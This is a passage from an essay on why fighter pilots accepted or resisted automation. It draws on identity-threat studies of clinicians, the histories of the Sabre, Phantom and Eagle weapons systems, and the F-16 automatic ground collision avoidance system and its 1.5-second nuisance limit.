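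It is also easy to make people refuse an aid when they are choosing for themselves. At a Dutch university, 338 students spent five minutes writing about either Dutch cycling culture or flowers, then imagined buying a bicycle that came with a free battery to help with pedalling. The battery appealed to 78% of those who had written about flowers and 66% of those who had written about cycling, a modest difference.

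There is less evidence that people look down on users of an aid. Leung and colleagues found resistance even when choices were anonymous, so it doesn't require an audience. They suspect that an audience would strengthen it, and pilots nearly always have one. Fino mentions that some people call the pilots of remotely piloted aircraft unskilled. He replies that they are "just differently skilled", like every generation of pilots before them.

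### Doctors and psychologists

Doctors are a closer comparison with pilots than hobbyists who refuse a bread-maker, because doctors have careers and other people's lives to consider. In *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl described a diagnostic system called Sherlock to 164 medical students and 42 experienced physicians, then measured how much they resisted it and what they feared. Fear of losing professional capabilities, such as autonomy and control over decisions, correlated more strongly with resistance (0.53) than fear of losing status did (0.38). When both fears were in the same model, only fear of losing capabilities still predicted resistance.

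If pilots are like doctors, they should resist an aid that takes the controls more than one that only lowers their prestige. But the scale used with doctors mixes wounded pride with distrust of the system's advice, the two explanations that are hardest to separate in pilots. One of its statements about capabilities is that physicians using the system would be "less able to treat their patients well". A doctor could agree with that for either reason.

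Pye, Hazell and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals' Adoption*, adapted some of the same questions for 201 psychology professionals in Britain's National Health Service. Those who felt that generative AI threatened their professional capabilities were less inclined to use it (standardised coefficient −0.20), as were those who felt it threatened their personal sense of self (−0.16). The perceived usefulness of the AI mattered more than three times as much (0.67 to 0.69). On these figures, the surest way to get professionals to use a machine seems to be to convince them that it works. But the figures may understate the role of identity, because the survey measured everything at one time, and people who feel threatened by a tool may also persuade themselves that it is useless.

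People who believe a tool works may still feel that it threatens their professional identity. For *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026) surveyed 158 medical students and clinicians in Germany. Most expected AI to make diagnosis quicker and more accurate, but those with higher expectations did not report clearly less threat to their identity. The sample was too small, and the measures too rough, to rule out a weak relationship.

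In *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues (2025) varied the design of an imaginary sepsis-prediction system in an experiment with 292 German medical students and physicians. Explaining how the system reached its answers raised participants' trust by 0.51, but also raised their sense of threat to their professional identity by 0.35. Higher trust reduced that threat by only about 0.07 (0.51 × 0.14), so the explanations left people feeling more threatened overall. Requiring a doctor's signature on the system's decisions also raised the threat. The finding about explanations complicates the usual advice to include them in automated systems. A pilot who can follow an aid's reasoning may also see more clearly how much of the job it can do.

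Both Jussupow and colleagues and Moldt and colleagues found that students felt more threatened than experienced doctors. In Korea, however, the older pilots, who were veterans of the Second World War, were less willing to accept a new gunsight. Perhaps the students feared for careers they had barely started, while the doctors were confident that no machine could copy what they did. The veterans already had a machine in the cockpit that was replacing a skill they had proven.

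### The case that pilots will take anything that wins

The fighter pilot myth also gives pilots a reason to welcome automation, because if victories measure their worth, they should want whatever produces more of them. The myth's tenets about skill and victories conflict only when an aid brings more victories with less skill, as with the automatic rod, which offered more fish for less credit.

Fighter pilots, unlike anglers, can be shot at, and that probably matters a great deal. When Leung and colleagues asked 200 people to imagine being keen cyclists who were buying a new bicycle, 57% wanted the free battery for weekend excursions and 80% wanted it for commuting through traffic. With the same imagined enthusiasm for cycling, people were more likely to want the battery when the purpose was to get somewhere. A pilot over enemy territory has a strong interest in getting home. The F-16 pilots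 in Cafarelli's simulator behaved more like the commuters, keeping some automation switched on even when they didn't much trust it.

According to The Strategy Bridge, Hankins argues that fighter pilots support technology when it emphasises their role and makes them better at dogfighting. His main example is the "Fighter Mafia", a group around Colonel John Boyd that campaigned in the 1960s and 1970s for agile fighters built to win close combat. Its members and allies distrusted complex new technology and long-range missiles. Yet the aircraft they championed became the F-16, whose flight-control computers do a great deal of work. The pilot still steers the aircraft and gets the credit. In the terms of the cooking experiment, the pilot does the flying with the machine's guidance.

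Critics of air force culture have sometimes oversimplified it. Carl Builder, an analyst at the think tank RAND, argued in *The Icarus Syndrome* (1994) that Air Force officers were more attached to the excitement of flight than to any theory of air power. Trew (2022) replies in *The Icarus Solution* that the service's relationship with technology is more complex than Builder suggested.

A high opinion of one's own skill may also be useful in combat. A pilot who hesitates in a fight may die, and somebody has to be willing to attack at bad odds. An air force might accept the mistakes of the overconfident pilot in the radar example if the same confidence made that pilot quicker and bolder elsewhere. This is speculation, and it would be a weak defence of overconfidence if training could teach pilots to be bold in general and modest about particular tasks.

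### Which aids each account expects pilots to refuse

The two accounts agree about many aids. Here, an aid "works" if it helps pilots win or survive, and a task is "prized" if pilots judge each other by it.

| Aid | If pilots protect their identity | If pilots want to win |
|---|---|---|
| Does a prized task and works | Refuse | Accept |
| Does a prized task and doesn't work | Refuse | Refuse |
| Does a dull task and works | Accept | Accept |
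| Does a dull task and doesn't work | No objection from pride | Refuse |

Both accounts predict that a pilot will refuse an unreliable aid that does a prized task, so such a refusal is poor evidence for either. These cases are common in the historical record because the first version of an aid often works badly. The most informative cases involve aids that do a prized task and have been shown to work.

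If engineers make an aid more reliable and pilots start using it, they were probably worried about reliability. The change may take time, since Scielzo and Lin saw trust recover slowly in their simulator. If reliability stays the same and pilots start using the aid once the air force gives them credit for using it well, identity was probably the obstacle. Pilots who reject an aid in exercises, where reputations are at stake, but switch it on in combat would also fit the identity explanation.

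The identity account has its own weakness, because identities can change. In Hankins's summary of Fino, pilots kept the image of the flying knight but also became flying scientists. A historian can therefore say that an aid threatened pilots' identity if they refused it, or that their identity adapted if they accepted it. To explain these choices, the account has to specify the tasks pilots prize before anyone knows which aids they refused.

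### Other services and other countries

Fino's evidence covers one part of one air force. A reader who commented on Hankins's review pointed out that the US Navy faced almost the same problems, especially with the F-4 Phantom, and found very different solutions. Hankins agreed that the comparison deserved attention and thought it would need its own book. If two American services differed that much with the same aircraft, nationality alone won't explain how pilots treat automation.

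The myth has European roots. Reineke and Borkenstein describe how the flying aces of the First World War carried the old figure of the chivalrous knight into a new kind of war. Today many European pilots fly American fighters, and some train alongside Americans in Texas, so one would expect their culture to be similar to that of American pilots, though this is an inference from shared history and training. Several of the experiments on identity took place in Germany and the Netherlands, which gives the inference some indirect support.

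There are hints of the same self-image elsewhere. Khera, reviewing *Tiger Check* for an Indian defence institute, quotes the adage "All men are born equal, then a few become fighter pilots". In August 2022 Ukraine's defence ministry called its fighter pilots "our knights of the sky". Ukrainians had earlier taken heart from the "Ghost of Kyiv", a largely mythical pilot who had supposedly shot down as many as 40 Russian aircraft in an old MiG-29. The Strategy Bridge suggests that Ukraine aimed such messages partly at Americans, so they are better evidence of what the public likes than of how Ukrainian pilots see themselves.

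Soviet-style air forces should be the most interesting comparison. Western writers commonly describe Soviet interceptor pilots as working under close direction from ground controllers, who told them where to fly and when to attack. It is only speculation, but pilots used to taking instructions might find it easy to take them from a machine, or they might guard their remaining discretion more closely. The Soviet Union did celebrate individual victories. Ivan Kozhedub, its leading ace of the Second World War, had more than 60 and was made a Hero of the Soviet Union three times.

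The United States nearly adopted a similar arrangement. In the Air Force's plans for its "1954 Interceptor", the pilot would take off and then hand over to a fire-control system, which would steer the aircraft towards a target assigned by a ground control centre, switch on the radar and fire the missiles. The autopilot would then fly the aircraft home. According to an Air Force report, the pilot was "merely" needed to watch over "the maze of gadgetry which surrounded him". The aircraft never appeared in that form, though the F-102 and F-106 grew out of the project. Fino told Laslie and Wetzel that he wondered what interceptor pilots thought of the arrangement, because the report didn't include their views. Comparing those pilots with the fighter pilots in his book would show how close direction affects a pilot's attitude to machines, without also having to compare two countries.

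## How US fighter pilots received automated gunsights, radar and missiles, 1950 to 1980

Fino studied three front-line US Air Force fighters: the F-86 Sabre in the Korean War, the F-4 Phantom II in the Vietnam War and the F-15 Eagle in two sets of trials in 1977. Each had new equipment for shooting down other aircraft, and pilots had many opinions about it. Some of the equipment worked far better than the rest, so comparing the three aircraft helps to separate pilots' pride from sound doubts about the equipment.

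### The Sabre's gunsight in Korea

A pilot who fires at an aircraft crossing in front has to aim ahead of it, because bullets take time to arrive. The angle, called the lead, is roughly ωt, where ω is the rate at which the line from the pilot to the target is turning and t is the bullets' time of flight. A gyroscope can measure ω while the pilot keeps the target in the sight, but t depends on the range, which a gyroscope cannot measure.

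In an invented example, a target 1,500 feet away is crossing at 400 feet per second, and the bullets average 3,000 feet per second. The bullets take half a second to arrive, and the target moves 200 feet in that time. If the pilot has set the range to 1,000 feet by mistake, the sight allows for only a third of a second, and the bullets pass about 67 feet behind the target. That is about twice the length of a MiG-15, the Sabre's main opponent, which was about 33 feet long.

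Early Sabres had the Mark 18, essentially the sight that Mustang pilots had used in the Second World War. According to the National Museum of the USAF's *Sabre Pilot*, the pilot set a switch to the enemy aircraft's wingspan, adjusted the range by hand and aimed through a dotted circle projected on slanted glass. The Mark 18's replacement, the A-1C(M), took the range from a radar in the Sabre's nose, so the pilot had one less task in a fight.

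The pilot still had to find the MiG, get close behind it and hold the sight on it steadily. *All the Missiles Work* (Fino, 2010) quotes a warning from a 1948 Air Force lecture that even with an A-1 sight, a pilot would have to be within 800 yards to score hits.

Veterans of the Second World War were less willing than younger pilots to accept the new sight. Laslie and Wetzel attribute this to the fighter pilot myth, which made the older men shun technical knowledge. They add that the veterans' opinions carried weight because they had higher kill ratios (more enemy aircraft shot down for each one lost). Younger pilots learned to work with the equipment, and their kill ratios rose. By the end of the Korean War, Sabre pilots had realised they were more lethal when they worked with the equipment.

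Kill ratios are a poor measure of a gunsight, which weakens this account's suggestion that the veterans' reluctance was disuse caused by professional identity. Air & Space Magazine's *The F-86 Sabre, Hero of the Early Jet Age* reports a museum curator's view that the Sabre's famous ratio of ten to one is probably inflated and that five or six to one is more reasonable. Even that lower ratio partly reflects the Americans' greater skill, especially against Chinese and North Korean pilots. The veterans' advantage over their younger colleagues is also hard to interpret, because formation leaders did most of the shooting while their wingmen protected them, and experienced pilots were more likely to lead. Practice may have contributed as much as the sight to the younger pilots' improvement.

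How often the sight worked also matters, but Laslie and Wetzel give no failure rate. The sight depended on a vacuum-tube radar in an aircraft that shook when its six heavy machine guns fired. Its successor, the A-4, needed highly trained technicians to keep it working. Radar sights of the period could also lock on to the ground at low altitude. A pilot whose sight had gone wrong during a fight had some reason to go back to the methods he knew.

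Both groups may have been right, because the same sight could be more accurate than some pilots and less accurate than others. From 500 feet, setting the range a third too short would put the bullets 22 feet off, compared with 67 feet in the example above. A veteran who could judge lead by eye and held his fire until he was very close might therefore have gained little from the radar, while a new pilot, who was more likely to shoot from too far away, might have gained a lot.

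### The Phantom's missiles in Vietnam

The first Phantoms that the Air Force sent to Vietnam had no built-in gun and relied on two missiles that the Navy had developed, the Sparrow and the Sidewinder. The Sparrow steers towards radar energy that the launching aircraft bounces off the target, so the Phantom's radar had to stay locked on until the missile hit. The Sidewinder homes on heat. The early model worked only from a narrow cone behind the target, where it could detect the hot exhaust, and it would not guide if the pilot launched it while turning hard.

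Air Force planners had designed for a war against formations of Soviet bombers flying high and straight, and both services tested their missiles mostly against targets that flew that way. The 1948 lecture had also argued that jets were becoming so fast that most pilots would be unable to work out an interception themselves.

Some pilots objected early to giving up the gun. Frederick "Boots" Blesse, who had shot down ten aircraft in Korea, recalled arguing about it in about 1953 or 1954 with William Momyer, then a colonel. Blesse wanted to keep the gun for fights inside about 2,000 feet, because a missile travelled some 1,500 feet before it armed. He compared the gun to a knife in a phone booth. Momyer replied that fighter pilots "get a couple of kills with a gun" and then expect it to be around forever. When Blesse said that a pilot could do without a gun only if the missile worked, Momyer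 answered, "All the missiles work." Blesse told the story in 1977, and Fino points out that he got either the date or the place of the argument wrong.

Momyer's reply was a version of the identity explanation. He mistook a technical objection for attachment to an old weapon, and he was wrong about the missiles.

The Air Force's own missile at the time was the Falcon, made by Hughes Aircraft. The radar-guided version contained 72 vacuum tubes and had only a contact fuse, so it had to hit the target to explode. In the official test results Fino gives, seven of the 48 Falcons launched between January and September 1956, or about 15%, intercepted their targets. The Air Force's weapons centre in Yuma, Arizona, found that 37.5% of the Falcons in storage failed their first inspection, and a later check found another 16.5% unfit for use. The Air Force withdrew an improved model in January 1957 and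 brought it back six months later, after Hughes had corrected some of the faults.

A more generous official evaluation in 1956 gave each Falcon a 0.25 probability of hitting and a salvo of three a 0.578 probability of scoring at least one hit. The second figure is 1 − 0.75³, which is correct only if the three missiles fail independently. But all three depended on the same radar and would all miss if it lost its lock. The evaluation did warn that the fire-control system was complex enough to cause trouble even if the missile was reliable.

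The heat-seeking Falcon was also hard to maintain, needing 19 technicians for its test equipment alone. The Sidewinder was much simpler, because the Navy had designed it for cramped aircraft carriers. At a demonstration in 1955, Hughes engineers offered the Navy's team space in a room with controlled temperature and humidity, but the team kept its missiles on a mattress in the back of a pickup truck. In 1957, the Air Force reluctantly adopted the Sidewinder too.

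In the Air Force's Phantoms, firing a Sparrow took two people, the pilot in front and a second qualified pilot in the back seat who operated the radar. In a close fight, the pilot in back fixed the antenna pointing straight ahead, and the pilot in front steered until the enemy was inside the ring of his optical sight. The pilot in back then locked the radar on to the target and switched it back to tracking. The pilot in front turned to aim ahead of the target, waited until it was in range, and fired. They had to do all this while the enemy was trying to get away. Steve Ritchie, one of the Air Force's Vietnam aces, later complained about where the designers had put several vital switches.

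Other airmen called the man in the back the "GIB", for "guy in back", and Fino says the name was somewhat derogatory. This is fair evidence for the identity explanation, because both men were pilots but the one who worked the radar had lower standing.

Fino's account of a fight on 14 May 1967 shows how the system could fail. Phantoms from Da Nang were escorting bombers to a target near Hanoi when they met a large force of MiG-17s. Captain James Craig got behind one and asked his back-seater, First Lieutenant James Talley, for a radar lock. Before Talley could get one, the MiG turned sharply towards them and the range began closing fast, so Craig fired a Sparrow anyway. Its motor never lit, and it fell to the ground. Soon afterwards Craig got behind another MiG, about a mile away, and fired a second Sparrow with the radar apparently locked on. That missile also fell to the ground.

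Craig's first shot broke the rules for using the Sparrow because he fired without the radar lock the missile needs to steer. But its motor was dead, so it would have missed even if he had done everything correctly. The second failure seems to have been caused by the equipment.

Some of the Phantoms that day carried a gun in a pod under the fuselage. Blesse, by then a colonel in charge of flying operations at Da Nang, had needed approval to fit it from General Momyer, who commanded the Seventh Air Force. Craig's crew and one other each shot down a MiG with the gun that afternoon. A third crew shot one down with a Sparrow.

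For the whole war, the figures usually quoted are about one kill for every ten Sparrows fired and somewhat under one for every five Sidewinders. A Phantom normally carried four Sparrows. If each had a one in ten chance of a kill and they failed independently, firing all four gave about a 34% chance of at least one kill (1 − 0.9⁴).

Those rates count every launch, including those by crews who were too close, too far away or turning too hard. Laslie and Wetzel blame the Air Force's disappointing results partly on poor pilot training and inexperienced crews. Anderegg, who flew 170 combat missions in Phantoms, recalls a feeling that they had "the wrong jets, unreliable weapons, and inadequate training" in *Sierra Hotel* (2001), a history of Air Force fighters in the decade after Vietnam. Better training would certainly have raised the hit rates, but a pilot deciding how far to trust a missile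 has to go by the results crews like his are getting.

The conditions were also much harder than those the missiles were built for. Commanders commonly required pilots to identify a target by eye before firing, for good reason. In the fight on 14 May, Craig briefly mistook some of the American bombers for MiGs. But the requirement took away the Sparrow's main advantage, its long range, and brought crews into the close, turning fights where it worked worst. The missile's minimum range was about 3,000 feet, roughly the maximum effective range of an aircraft cannon. A Phantom without a gun therefore had no weapon for the situation Blesse had described.

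So the pilots' doubts about the missiles were right, and for the most part their behaviour wasn't disuse. Craig tried his missiles first. Major James Hargrove, who led Craig's formation that day, asked a few months later for the Navy's newer version of the Sidewinder instead, which he thought would be much better for close-in fighting. These pilots distinguished between one missile and another, and between long range and short, as people with well-calibrated trust should. Headquarters relied too much on the missiles. By leaving out the gun, the Air Force had automated a task without enough regard for how crews would have to fight, which is close to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse.

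The missiles' poor record doesn't fully justify pilots' reluctance to use them. A missile that hits one time in ten is still better than a gun that can't reach the target. If a pilot had a MiG two miles in front of him and time to set up a shot, refusing to fire would usually have been disuse. The record justified wanting a gun as well as missiles, but not going back to guns alone. Fino also thinks that pilots were "exceedingly stubborn" in adjusting their tactics to new technology, and the missiles' failures don't fully excuse that stubbornness.

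Pilots can also dislike a machine because they can't tell whether it is working. Anderegg says that fighter pilots in the 1970s hated electronic countermeasures, the equipment that jams or deceives enemy radar. The signals were invisible, and a pilot "never knew how he was doing". If nobody fired a missile at him, the jamming might have worked, or there might have been no missile in the area. Anderegg doesn't say that pilots switched the equipment off, but they could continue to under-trust a reliable device if they never saw evidence that it worked.

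### The Eagle and the trials of 1977

The F-15's radar could find and track several aircraft at long range, and its missiles could destroy them before the pilot saw them. Sharp eyesight had been one of the marks of a great fighter pilot, so if pilots were defending their traditional skills, they should have strongly disliked the new radar and missiles.

Fino told Laslie and Wetzel that pilots' attitudes to their advanced weapons changed significantly between the F-4 Phantom and the F-15, though in a more nuanced way than he had expected. F-15 squadrons rearranged their formations to get the most out of the radar, which suggests that pilots had come to rely more on these weapons. Fino originally planned to study only this change, through two sets of air combat trials known as AIMVAL-ACEVAL, but he then went back to the Phantom and the Sabre to see whether anything similar had happened before.

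*The Coming Close Air Support Fly-Off* (Fino, 2017) explains how the trials came about. In 1975 the Air Force and the Navy were developing an improved Sidewinder together, but each also wanted its own new short-range heat-seeking missile. Congress cancelled the two separate projects and ordered the Air Intercept Missile Evaluation (AIMVAL) to help the services agree on a single design. The Pentagon added the Air Combat Evaluation (ACEVAL) because nobody knew how many Soviet MiG-21s one F-15 or Navy F-14 could match in combat.

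Both tests took place in 1977 at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The F-15s and F-14s flew separately against small F-5E fighters playing the enemy. Instruments recorded each aircraft's position and when its pilot fired, computers predicted whether the simulated missile would have destroyed its target, and observers on the ground told pilots when they had been shot down. AIMVAL used more than 1,000 trials and 2,600 flights to compare five missile concepts, from simple ones that the pilot had to point straight at the target to sensitive ones that he could aim with his helmet. None of the missiles was satisfactory, because they all had trouble picking out a fighter against the hot desert.

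ACEVAL consisted of 720 trials and 3,222 flights, in which the organisers varied the number of aircraft on each side and how the fights began. One analyst concluded that the more fighters there were in a fight, the closer the ratio of losses came to one to one.

The trials are weaker evidence about automation than their size suggests. The instrumented range was only 30 miles across, so the organisers made F-15 and F-14 crews identify targets by eye before firing. The same rule had applied in Vietnam, and it removed most of the benefit of a long-range radar. The Navy responded by fitting its F-14s with a television sight that let crews identify aircraft from farther away, which the Air Force protested was unfair. Nobody fired a real missile, so the trials couldn't test whether missiles would work when crews pulled the trigger, which was what Phantom crews had doubted most. The Air Force's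 Tactical Air Command warned in its final report on ACEVAL that the results did not apply directly to any real air combat.

The arguments around the trials suggest a change in attitude. Blesse had objected to relying on missiles, but in 1977 both services hoped to avoid having to identify targets by eye so that they could use their missiles at full range. After AIMVAL, they sped up work on a new radar-guided missile. However, the people making these arguments were mostly officials who wanted their own service's aircraft to look good, so their views can't be assumed to represent those of ordinary squadron pilots.

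Equipment on both new and older aircraft improved a great deal between Vietnam and 1977. The F-15 carried a new version of the Sparrow with solid-state electronics, and its pilot could work the radar and weapons with switches on the throttle and stick while looking outside. *Fox Two* (1977), a Marine squadron's magazine, describes "long-awaited improvements" to a later model of the Phantom, including solid-state radar parts that failed less often.

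The timing suggests that reliability had been the pilots' main worry, but the pilot force was also changing. Anderegg reports that the number of pilots with combat experience fell steeply within five years of the war, as many left to fly for airlines. He says those who stayed changed how they trained and how they thought about themselves. Some of the new enthusiasm may therefore have come from pilots who had never seen a Sparrow missile fail.

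### Complaints about avionics in the 1980s

In January 1984 the Air Force was planning a highly automated successor to the F-15. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward the Totally Integrated Airplane* (1984) says automation would add to the pilot's role, not reduce it. Pilots were already receiving so much information that, according to the general in charge of the F-16 programme, a pilot often "doesn't know what to do first". Lieutenant General Robert Russ, who was responsible for research and development, said combining all the new technologies would take an enormous effort but was "doable".

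Four years later, Russ was in charge of Tactical Air Command, whose squadrons had to use the equipment, and he was less positive about it. McDaniel, in *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, cites his 1988 complaint that unreliable avionics (an aircraft's electronic systems) were a major problem, and that software and integration were becoming too complex and expensive. McDaniel, who worked at an Air Force medical research laboratory, adds that the rush to automate was making aircraft perform worse overall.

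Designers at the time wanted pilots to manage the aircraft's systems rather than control the aircraft themselves. Taken to its conclusion, this meant letting a machine control the flight path. McDaniel says pilots rejected the idea because the technology of the day could not do the job as well or as reliably as they could.

The pilots' stated reason is a claim about performance, and McDaniel accepts it without giving a measured comparison. Pilots were already flying the F-16, which computers kept stable, so they did not object to all automation of flight. But choosing where to go in a fight is also the task pilots prize most, and pride would have led them to the same answer. McDaniel's account supports the performance explanation only as far as the pilots' stated reason was their real one.

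McDaniel gives several reasons why pilots were wary. Computers needed more data than older equipment, so people made more mistakes entering it, and the sensors that supplied the rest were not always accurate. Digital systems generally failed less often than the ones they replaced, but their failures tended to be worse and were often total. Some faults lasted only a moment and technicians could not reproduce them on the ground, so a pilot could report a frightening failure and get the aircraft back with nothing repaired. McDaniel concludes that pilots "have learned not to trust these systems", check them constantly and resist designs that fully automate critical functions.

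But his accident examples all involve airliner crews who relied on automation too much. In one, an L-1011 on autopilot descended into a Florida swamp while its crew dealt with a faulty warning light. Such accidents are a good reason not to leave a pilot merely watching a machine, but they are weak evidence of whether fighter pilots trusted their equipment too little.

McDaniel's remedy was to treat automation as a matter of degree. He lists ten levels above fully manual control, from equipment that amplifies what the pilot does to a function that runs without any attention. In between are systems that suggest an action, wait for the pilot's consent, or act after a delay unless the pilot objects. The first of his 16 rules is that the pilot must be able to override or disconnect any automated function. Most of the automation pilots resisted was at the top of this scale, and they could accept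 a good deal of the automation at lower levels.

### New skills in place of old ones

Fino's main finding is that automation changed the skills a fighter pilot needed without removing the need for skill. The F-15's radar, he writes in a passage that Laslie and Wetzel quote, "had not obviated the operator and his skills; it had redefined them". A Sabre pilot had to hold a gunsight steady on a turning MiG. A Phantom crew had to get a radar lock and keep within the missile's limits, with two people working together. An Eagle pilot had to combine information from the radar and other sensors, then get into position to fire at an enemy who might still be out of sight. (Fino flew the F-15 himself, so he knows how hard that is, and he also has a stake in others thinking it hard.)

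This fits poorly with the simplest identity explanation, in which pilots defend a fixed set of tasks. The F-15 took over more of the traditional job than the Phantom did, so it should have met more resistance, but it apparently met less. The obvious difference is that the F-15's equipment worked better.

The history better fits a more modest version of the explanation, in which pilots want other pilots to recognise them as skilled, but what counts as skill can change. Hankins similarly describes the new technology as broadening the culture without replacing it. On this view, resistance should come mainly from the pilots most invested in the old skills, and should fade once squadrons learn to admire the new ones. This matches the veterans in Korea reasonably well, but it adds little in Vietnam, where the missiles' failures are enough to explain the complaints.

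The F-15 may have won pilots over partly because it gave many more of them a chance to shoot down an enemy aircraft themselves, even though its equipment devalued some old skills. In Korea and Vietnam, a wingman's job was mostly to stay close to his leader and protect him. F-15 pilots flew farther apart to make better use of their radars, and even the least experienced wingman could find and attack a target.

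## The automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16

Auto-GCAS takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and hands it back to the pilot within a few seconds. Development began in 1984, in a decade when, according to McDaniel, pilots rejected the idea of letting a machine control an aircraft's flight path. The US Air Force did not bring the system into service on the F-16 until 2014. The system's history suggests that money and immature technology contributed to the delay at least as much as distrust did, although Brill and colleagues present it as a case of distrust killing pilots.

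Auto-GCAS prevents crashes known as controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, either unaware of the danger or unable to avoid it. The pilot may be disoriented or absorbed in a target, or may have lost consciousness in a hard turn. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, cites Air Force statistics on its *Auto GCAS* page that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes. The share of deaths is probably so much higher because pilots who know their aircraft is doomed can eject, while those who are unconscious or unaware of the danger do not.

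### How the system works

Niedober, Ho and colleagues describe how the system works in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain. A computer projects the aircraft's path over the map, builds a profile of the nearby ground based on the aircraft's position and manoeuvring, and compares the two. If the comparison shows that a collision is imminent, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times as heavy as normal. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear.

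Auto-GCAS calculates whether the aircraft would clear the ground if it rolled and pulled up, and it starts that recovery only when the aircraft would barely clear. The projection has to include the recovery because a straight line from the nose of a diving aircraft always meets the ground, and a system that checked only that line would interrupt every dive. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested the system, the recovery begins at the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile.

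The pilot can end the recovery at any time, so the system satisfies McDaniel's first rule, that pilots must be able to override any automated function. The head-up display (the glass in front of the pilot that shows flight information) also warns the pilot before a recovery. When the system detects a possible collision, two arrowhead-shaped chevrons appear on the left and right of the display. They move towards each other and meet when the pull-up is due.

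### Why avoiding the ground comes third

The designers worked to three rules, ranked in order of importance. Air Combat Command gives them as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The first forbids the system to make the aircraft lose control, to exceed the limits of the aircraft or its pilot, or to put either in danger. Under the second, it must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, attacks ground targets, dogfights or flies in close formation. Preventing collisions comes last. (Niedober and colleagues call the second rule "do not impede".)

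Auto-GCAS can prevent more crashes by ranking collision avoidance below convenience, because pilots can switch it off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious version would prevent every crash while on, but pulled up so early and so often that pilots switched it off on a fifth of the flights where they would need it. It would prevent 80 crashes out of 100. A version that prevented only 98% of crashes while on, but that pilots left on for 95% of those flights, would prevent 93. The real difference could be larger, because pilots would find the cautious version most annoying when flying low, which is also when they most need protection.

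Engineers use the term "nuisance activation" for an automatic recovery that begins before the pilot thinks it is necessary. Older ground-collision systems only warned the pilot. A former F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalls that the aircraft's earlier warning system usually worked, though late or very low, and that it also gave nuisance alarms and false instructions to pull up. Niedober and colleagues say that nuisance warnings led pilots to turn such systems off. A nuisance activation is more disruptive than a false warning because it takes control from a pilot who may be in the middle of an attack.

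### The 1.5-second limit

The developers ran flight tests to find out how early was too early for an automatic recovery to start. Pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The researchers concluded that a recovery must be aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, and that pilots would accept it only if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground.

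Earlier attempts to define a nuisance had used height above the ground, but a simplified dive shows why time works better. In a 30-degree dive, an aircraft flying at 450 knots (about 231.5 metres per second) loses height at half that speed, about 116 metres per second, so it drops about 174 metres in 1.5 seconds.

The pull-up costs more height. If a 5 g pull leaves about 4 g to bend the path upwards after gravity has taken its share, the aircraft follows a curve of radius

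R = V² / (4*g*),

where V is the speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The radius here is about 1,366 metres. Levelling out from a dive of angle γ takes a height of R(1 − cos γ), or about 183 metres from 30 degrees. The aircraft must therefore start pulling up at least 183 metres above flat ground, and the pilot will accept an automatic recovery from 357 metres down. These figures assume constant speed, wings already level and an instant 5 g, so they are a little optimistic. An aircraft that first had to spend a second rolling upright would need another 116 metres.

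| Dive at 450 knots | Height lost in 1.5 seconds | Height lost in the pull-up | Earliest acceptable start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 60 m | 21 m | 81 m |
| 30 degrees | 174 m | 183 m | 357 m |

A fixed trigger height of 357 metres would suit the steep dive but would interrupt the shallow one more than eight seconds before the last chance to recover. If the height were lowered to 81 metres to suit the shallow dive, the aircraft would hit the ground in the steep one.

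Accounts of the limit differ in wording. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues write that the recovery begins when the "time available to avoid ground impact" is 1.5 seconds. This must mean the time left to start a recovery that works, which agrees with Niedober and colleagues' wording, and not the time left before the crash. In the steep dive, an aircraft 1.5 seconds from hitting the ground has 174 metres left and needs 183, so it would crash even with a perfect pull-up. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons and colleagues (2015) at one point give the limit as the moment when the recovery "will just miss the ground", without mentioning the 1.5 seconds. But they also define the "nuisance budget" as the time between when a recovery stops being a nuisance and when it would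 only just succeed. All three papers describe that interval.

The sources also differ on what the 1.5 seconds means, a smaller difference but a harder one to settle. Koltai and colleagues write as if the system always fires at the 1.5-second point, while Niedober and colleagues treat the 1.5 seconds as the total allowance for errors in the map, the navigation and the prediction of the recovery. On the second description, which fits the word "budget" better, the 1.5-second point is the earliest the system should fire, so the designers' safety margins for those errors must together fit inside the budget. That gives them 174 metres in the steep dive but only 60 in the shallow one. A nuisance-free system therefore needs a good map and accurate navigation, which engineers of the early 1980s would have found hard to provide.

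The limit also rules out relying on a warning. Niedober and colleagues cite evidence that even pilots who are aware of the situation need at least two seconds to consistently begin a proper recovery. In the steep dive, a warning would have to sound at about 415 metres, half a second before pilots stop regarding it as a nuisance. Waiting that half second would leave some of them too little time to react. An automatic recovery can start later because it doesn't have to allow for human reaction time, and it also works when the pilot is unconscious.

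The designers made Auto-GCAS more acceptable to pilots by briefly giving it more authority. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that it does not activate sooner than they would pull up themselves. A nuisance activation would annoy a pilot who worries about the mission and imply to a proud one that he or she was about to crash. The 1.5-second limit is good design because it deals with both objections, but for the same reason we cannot tell from pilots' acceptance of Auto-GCAS which objection mattered more.

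### Thirty years from first tests to service

The first version of the system flew on an experimental F-16 in 1984. According to Niedober and colleagues, it measured the distance to the ground with a radar altimeter and covered only some of the speeds and manoeuvres the aircraft was capable of. The system gained a digital map between 1990 and 1992. Until 1997 the team used the system as an aid to other flight tests and did not make it a main subject of research.

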